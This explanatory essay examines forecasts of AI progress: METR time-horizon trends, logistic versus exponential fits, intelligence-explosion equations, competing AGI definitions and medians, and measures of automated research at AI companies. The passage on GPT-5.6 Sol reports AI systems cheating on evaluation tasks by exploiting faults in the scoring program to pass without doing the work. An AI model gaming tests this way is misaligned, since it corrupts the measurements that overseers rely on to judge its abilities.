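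In Roodman's example economy, output feeds population, capital, skills and technology, and growth can still explode for any $\phi$ above $-9$, so ideas could become much harder to find than they are now without preventing it. But if population grows independently of output, growth can explode only if $\phi$ is above about $-1.6$. The measured value of $-3$ is below that, so growth settles to a steady rate. The thresholds depend on Roodman's illustrative values for the importance of each input, but the contrast shows how much the outcome depends on whether more output leads to more workers. AI that could replace people completely would return the economy to the explosive case.

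The equations can't predict whether the explosion would last. When Roodman added natural resources that growth depletes to the model, output took off and then collapsed. The equations also assume that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which may not hold if production has weak links.

Alexander raised the practical version of this problem in a comment under his post. He wrote that an AI might double what a researcher achieves, but a second AI might not triple it. For the loop to work, extra spending on AI has to keep producing more research without a matching increase in the number of people.

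## Fitting curves to recent AI progress

Whether AI could restore the loop between output and research depends on what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. Each system has a definite release date, so this series largely avoids the problem of dating long processes. Most of the uncertainty is in the horizon itself, which METR has to estimate by fitting a curve before it can fit a trend.

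### From task results to a time horizon

METR uses a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them against the clock. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

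$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. This curve plots success against task length rather than calendar time, so its S-shape doesn't imply that progress will level off.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so doubling the length of a task nearly halves the odds of success. A system with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and, if the same curve held at the extremes, a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very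 short tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system works on it. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

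METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The fit does not account for the uncertainty in each horizon estimate, which is often a factor of two or more.

### How the window changes the doubling time

The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The growth rate from 2023 onward was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so the choice of starting year made little difference. It made a large difference in the new estimates that METR (2026) published in January from a larger set of tasks. The table converts the new doubling times into growth rates and applies each rate for two years, starting from the estimated 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

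| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years | Projected horizon, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 256 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 303-fold | 1,618 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the projections are just under two weeks, just over six weeks, and 40 weeks. The statistical uncertainty is also large. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives projections from 124 to 605 hours.

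The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which implies 105-fold growth over two years, about a third of the growth implied by the new set. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 2019 row mixes the two sets because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

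In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. If the correction affected only the newest models, the 89-day doubling time would become roughly 93 days, a small change compared with the effect of the window.

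Later results favour the faster trends. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at the three rates gives horizons of about 8, 10 and 14 hours after four months. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about that time and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. But the 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the starting point is too uncertain for one later model to settle which trend is right.

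### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a logistic curve, which they call a sigmoid, is about as well supported as an exponential one. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's old-set horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported an inflection point far in the future.

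They also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. Their model multiplies two kinds of ability:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training have $r = 0$. Both $b$ and $r$ follow logistic curves. When base ability begins to level off, reasoning is still rising and can keep the product growing. For a simplified version with evenly spaced logistic curves, Ge and colleagues prove that growth continues at a gradually falling rate until the last curve passes its inflection point, and then levels off. Their fitted inflection dates are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

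They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between fitted and measured horizons in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has an advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize the mean squared error used to score the curves, while METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In the mean squared error, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a ten-second horizon. A logistic curve with the reported inflection date, steep enough to reach GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds in March 2023, whereas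 METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is off by a factor of more than fifty, but this adds only about 2 to the mean squared error. The score therefore mainly shows that a logistic curve fits the last year or so of data closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the reported inflection date implies a value for the ceiling. METR's old-set estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve with its inflection point in early June must therefore level off at a little over 200 minutes.

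Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that level, with 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had added it to the chart seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper didn't include it. The range around its estimate was wide enough to include the plateau, but the next models' results were too high to fit it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Part of the rise could come from the new tasks, but even if they raised the plateau by 55%, as they did GPT-5's horizon, the plateau would still be below five and a half hours.

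The two-part model predicts a later plateau, staying close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattening. But that exponential was the slow one, which doubles about every 196 days. It starts from 173 minutes in November 2025 and reaches only about six and a half hours by early July 2026. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was nearly twice that in February. Measured horizons were already well above both curves before the two curves were predicted to separate.

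These results rule out that particular plateau, but progress could still level off higher up. METR distrusts such fits because, as described earlier, early data reveal little about the ceiling. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their explanation also remains possible. If growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, a trend line can't predict when the next breakthrough will fail to arrive.

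### Refitting the horizons

Both sides of the dispute over logistic and exponential growth take METR's horizons as given. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated those horizons in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a curve on which difficulty can rise at different rates for tasks of different lengths but never falls.

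They tried two models. The simpler one adds the flexible curve to METR's approach. The other comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. It gives every task its own difficulty and allows for related tasks being hard or easy together and for repeated attempts giving similar results. The last feature proved important. If attempts were independent, an AI system should succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it tries, but the actual figure was 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

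For comparison, they used a slightly improved version of METR's original method, in which success falls with task length at the same rate for every AI system. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and predicted success on the fifth. This tests how well a model predicts results on unfamiliar tasks, but not how well it forecasts future AI systems. Both new models had better average scores than the comparison model on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same predictions.

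The improvement comes from a flat stretch in the difficulty curve. Tasks that take a person from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4 was in the flat stretch, where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in horizon. Growth rates measured from 2023 therefore start in one of the least reliable parts of the scale.

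They also estimated each system's general ability directly, without converting it into human working time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability on its tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense. It shows a steady rise under either interpretation. The method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't build in the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

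### Beyond sixteen hours

A bigger problem for forecasting is that AI systems have become too capable for the tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and the other lengths are estimates. When it added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart still ends with that model, according to Nguyen and Fithian. By August, METR hadn't added several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

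METR did publish figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate post in June 2026, but they depended on how it scored cheating. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. METR didn't consider any of them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the earlier table.

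Cheating has a large effect at this level because few tasks are long enough to show where success begins to fall. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% at a task length beyond the data, and rescoring a few attempts can move that point a long way. This could affect the shape of the trend as well as the latest value. Inflated values at the end of a series can look like acceleration, and a limit on what METR can measure can look like a plateau.

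Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create and time. They might also have another flat stretch, or a steep one, which would change what a doubling means. They also wouldn't fix the narrow range of tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and people do them with little background knowledge. METR found exponential trends in other kinds of work too, but the horizons differed greatly, and AI systems did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

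### Forecasts with shortening doublings

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecast behind it, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, included a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

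One of their reasons was that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might require new ones. They also argued that people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI system that matched people at every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

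Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if a machine stops making mistakes. It isn't absurd for such a measure to reach infinity at a finite date, though it would be for the number of people. But an infinite horizon would only mean that the system did tasks of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability. The system could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

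*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist who blogs as titotal, objects to the choice of curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The starting horizon then makes surprisingly little difference to the forecast. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

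| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 months | 60 months |
| 1 minute | 39 months | 86 months |
| 1 second | 42 months | 113 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a system that starts at one second instead of one hour, which is 3,600 times worse by this measure, reaches the forecast milestone only eight months later. The assumed 10% largely determines the forecast, and titotal argued that neither the data nor the stated reasons supported that particular curve.

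Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought that doublings would probably get shorter. His reasons concern what very long tasks require, so a poor fit to past data doesn't refute them. That is a fair defence of the general idea, but it means the 10% figure is a judgement, and a forecast based on it should also show results for 5% and zero.

METR's own comparison of curves doesn't resolve the question. METR says an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola, but that test used models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up. Three of its January 2026 estimates show how difficult the question is:

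- GPT-4, March 2023: 3.5 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 60 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 320 minutes

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 174 days on average, and between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 it doubled every 113 days. Each doubling therefore takes about 12% less time than the one before, close to the AI Futures assumption. But METR's 95% range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes. At 32 minutes, the average doubling time falls from 223 days in the first period to 82 in the second, a sharp acceleration. At 106 minutes, it rises from 145 days to 171, a slowdown. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because all three models faced much the same tasks and some of their errors probably cancel out, but moving the Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate within its range can still change the shape of the trend.

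### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second series can help distinguish continuous acceleration from a single change of pace. The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Nguyen and Fithian's second model, the index estimates the tests' difficulty and the systems' ability together. Because it doesn't convert ability into human working time, it can use many more kinds of test, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

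According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8. The rate has changed little since then. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

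This index can rise steadily while the time horizon grows exponentially. Ord illustrates this with chess ratings, which are based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. If a program gains 100 rating points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, by 78% a year. Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the measure, and neither description is more correct.

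If the index and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together, the AI Futures assumption can be checked against the index. Suppose the horizon doubles about every four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The rate of growth should then rise by more than a third in a year, taking the index from 15 points a year to about 20. The index rose about 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. This favours a change of pace in 2024 over continuous acceleration, but it isn't conclusive, because the two measures may not move together and an error of a few points in either model's score would change the result.

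The timing of the change fits the arrival of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that will eventually run out of room for improvement. If they are right, the faster rate would end too. The index shows no sign of a slowdown so far. A feedback loop in AI research could speed up progress again, but neither series contains a clear example from which to estimate its strength.

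### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is a supposed runaway process in which AI systems improve the software of their successors, which then improve software faster still. Ord describes the usual model, which economists first developed for research by people. Write $A$ for the efficiency of AI software, $L$ for the amount of research labour and $\delta$ for a constant. Then

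$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The number $\lambda$ determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the effort produces less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in METR's logistic curve, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive $\beta$, the percentage growth rate falls as software improves.

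If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the available computing power. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

With $C$ constant, this is the hyperbolic equation with $\varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$. Software efficiency has a blow-up date if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning that the benefit of extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord notes that this model describes efficiency, meaning more AI labour from the same computers, and doesn't directly represent greater intelligence.

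Li and colleagues take example values from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others. With $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.39. If software efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, the blow-up is 16.65 months away. Because growth accelerates, the first doubling then takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes four and a half months instead, the blow-up is 19 months away.

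The date also depends on $\lambda$ being larger than 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles progress. According to Ord, $\lambda$ is usually assumed to be at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ is slightly negative and there is no blow-up. One published estimate of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which has to exceed 1 for a blow-up, has a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, so both outcomes are within the range. Li and colleagues show that a probability distribution matching that range gives a 74% chance of a ratio above 1, but they say this doesn't validate the distribution or the estimate behind it.

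If progress came in large steps, chance would make the blow-up date very uncertain even if every parameter were known. The middle 90% of blow-up dates in their model range from 9.7 to 31.9 months when each improvement doubles efficiency, but only from 15.5 to 17.9 months when each improvement is 1%. They don't present any of these figures as forecasts.

### Why the equation stops applying before the blow-up

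In Li and colleagues' example, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. The seventh takes about three and a half weeks, the eleventh takes eight days, and the twenty-first takes about thirteen hours. People and computers would have to design, train, test and deploy new software within those times.

Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time, and he thinks it is very unlikely to shrink toward zero. Redesigning the tools around a model can take seconds, but improving its main training takes months, and developing new chip-making machines can take decades. If a round takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, the equation fails after six doublings, more than three months before its blow-up date. Software would by then be 64 times as efficient as at the start, a huge but finite gain.

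As mentioned earlier, a fixed delay prevents a blow-up in Li and colleagues' models, and their equation shows why. If every improvement takes a time $D$ to deploy, the research labour available today depends on the software that existed $D$ months ago. They replace $A$ with $B = A^{\beta}$, which turns the equation into

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = k\,B(t-D)^{\lambda/\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant. For the next $D$ months, the right side depends only on values of $B$ that are already known and finite, so $B$ can rise only by a finite amount. The same argument applies to the following $D$ months, and so on indefinitely, however short the delay.

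Growth is still fast with a delay. With a three-month delay and the same example values, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold 6.4 months later and a hundred-millionfold 6.4 months after that. These numbers are finite but no more believable than the blow-up date. The model leaves out limits on computing power and data, which would probably slow progress well before software reached such levels.

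Ord finds a different path plausible. AI progress would begin at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers, then speed up as AI took over more of the work and shortened each round of development. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a faster exponential rate, then level off as software approached its limits.

Measurements from one stretch of such a path can't show which stretch comes next, and the detection limit Li and colleagues calculated applies here too. The most helpful records are scarce. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' running time for every human working day. As Li and colleagues point out, that figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents did, so it can't be used as $L$ in the equation. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation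 times, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in those times would be evidence that the loop was getting faster, and a halt would show which part of the work was holding it back.

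## Forecasting AI as a date or as a period

The equations for a software intelligence explosion assume that AI systems do all the research from the first day. In practice, AI companies hand the work over piece by piece, so the handover, like the invention of farming, has no single date. The more common question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive has the same problem on a larger scale. AGI loosely means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. A system might write software better than almost anyone years before it can run a long project unaided, so a forecaster who gives one date has to decide which ability counts.

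AGI has already arrived by some definitions. Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California San Diego consider current language models to be AGI by reasonable standards. In a Turing test, judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Other researchers at the university found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Most forecasting questions set a higher bar for AGI than passing this test.

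### What counts as arrival

The forecasting site Metaculus has run one such question since January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system to pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to win a Turing-test competition;
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, with 90% accuracy;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
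- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The site later gave the question a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony, the user who wrote the question, votes on it with two AI experts he has chosen. Disagreement is likely, because the rules allow the system to train on no more than nine SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web has probably trained on more than that, so it could fail to qualify even if it can solve far harder mathematics.

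Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system". Its criteria, as copied in Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also be able to assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition of AGI that excludes physical work but is stricter in every other respect. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute counts AGI as having arrived when most of its panel agree that it exists.

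In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project says that an "automated coder" exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. No company is likely to face that choice, so the forecasters need something they can measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It subtracts one, since a factor of one means no help, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 for the automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

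The table gives the latest median found for each definition. A median is the date the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late.

| Milestone | Forecasters | When they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | 26 October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | 26 October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI, strict definition | Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
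| AGI, strict definition | Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |

Lifland's figure comes from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on past questions. The 2050 and 2047 medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. Including the other 20% would move the experts' median to the late 2050s.

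### How much the definition matters

On Metaculus, median forecasts made on the same day differ by just over three years depending on the definition. The institute's experts put AGI in 2050 but expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years earlier, though people often discuss the two milestones as if they were one. The choice of forecaster matters less, since the institute's two groups are three years apart on AGI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland are two years apart on the automated coder.

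Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts, though. In June 2026, Metaculus users expected a system that can build a model car to arrive in February 2033, about 17 years before the institute's experts expected one that doesn't have to do manual tasks. The institute's standard is higher in other ways and its panel is different, and no one can say how much of the gap comes from each.

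The uncertainty about when any one definition will be met is larger than the gaps between definitions. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system runs from March 2028 to October 2036, and the middle half of the experts' forecast runs from 2039 to 2065.

The medians also move quickly.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months away | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
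| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 | November 2030 |

For most of a year, the forecast date for the first milestone receded faster than time passed, as some of the fitted blow-up dates did. It then moved more than nine months closer in four months. The October forecast placed a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which was already more than a month in the past. Forecasters could assign probability to past dates because Metaculus dates arrival to the first public description of a system, even if judges accept that system later. They were allowing for the possibility that weakly general AI had already arrived but had not yet been confirmed.

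In November 2026 the AI Futures Project turned to a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought this likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, looked at much the same evidence and put the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

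### The case against a single date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for an arrival date at all. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built it. They argue that crossing an agreed threshold would bring no sudden change in what AI systems are like or how they affect society. Businesses would still need many more innovations before they could use the technology well, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), where both are affiliated, summarizes their view as the idea that AI's effects depend on long-term diffusion, or gradual spread into use.

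This argument is persuasive for most of the economy. A hospital that buys a very capable system still has to change its records, training and liability rules. The argument is weaker for AI research, because the company that builds a system can use it the same day. Even there, use may lag behind test results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. He used little data from Anthropic, which hadn't released figures in similar detail.

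Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to beliefs about history. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. The camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological brain, what timescale to judge technology on, and what path technical change follows. Knowing more about today's AI systems won't settle those questions, so Fisher and Severini want a wider range of people to count as experts. They also warn that belief in AGI can reinforce itself, since anyone who expects it has a reason to race to build it first.

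Asking "When will AGI arrive?" presupposes the strong position. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by first asking how likely AGI was before 2100. But Fisher and Severini's account fits arguments about the next century better than arguments about the next year. Lifland and colleagues, for example, changed their forecast mainly because of one new set of measurements. They still had to assume that a recent trend would continue, but someone with a quite different view of history could check that assumption within months.

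### When a date is useful

Some thresholds have legal force. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could act on such a declaration was therefore too strong. But in April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is much harder to dispute.

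Thresholds can also trigger precautions. Without one, a gradual change would never reach a day when the precautions were due. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

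Even with a defined threshold, people disagree about the date. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached its early-warning threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

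The figures show why they could disagree. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then account for a factor of about 1.7, just short of two, and the uncertainty is far larger than that shortfall. Few outsiders can check either estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, so some critics doubt it can act as a check.

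A single date does little harm if the change is quick compared with the uncertainty about when it will come. Suppose the arrival of AGI takes two years from beginning to end. The experts' middle range for the strict definition covers 26 years, so it hardly matters whether they date the beginning or the end. Metaculus users expect weakly general AI in ten months, so for their forecast the choice would matter a great deal.

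Another advantage of dated questions is that forecasters can turn out to be wrong. In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Someone who had predicted only gradual improvement would have learned nothing from that result.

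### Two measures of automated research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported how far AI had taken over their research. OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the threshold of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

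OpenAI's announcement gives a date for the change but doesn't show how it unfolded, including when the system first managed such tasks or how much of the company's research consists of them. OpenAI also chose the definition and decided that it had met it. The phrase "under human direction" can cover a lot of help. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

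Anthropic's figures are more useful to a forecaster because they show a process, but the share of tasks led by AI can rise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and AI leads one of them. If AI then makes it easy to run 34 extra experiments and leads them all, it leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the same 99. The share also doesn't measure whether the AI-led work was important or good, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

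Neither measure shows how much faster research is going, and staff impressions are a poor substitute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only 1.9 times as fast. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some may be real gains on work that wasn't holding up progress.

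### Forecasting a period

A forecast of a gradual change can be as definite as a forecast of an event if it is made in five steps:

1. Name a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly in the same way.
2. Forecast when it will pass 10%, 50% and 90%, with a range for each.
3. Forecast separately how long it will take to get from 10% to 90%.
4. State in advance what would count as a reversal.
5. Make separate forecasts for what AI can do, how much people use it, and what it does to the economy.

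The share of work led by AI is a reasonable measure of research automation, with two changes. It should weight each task by the hours a person would need, so that a small experiment doesn't count as much as a large project. Outside raters should also check a sample, using the same rules for every report.

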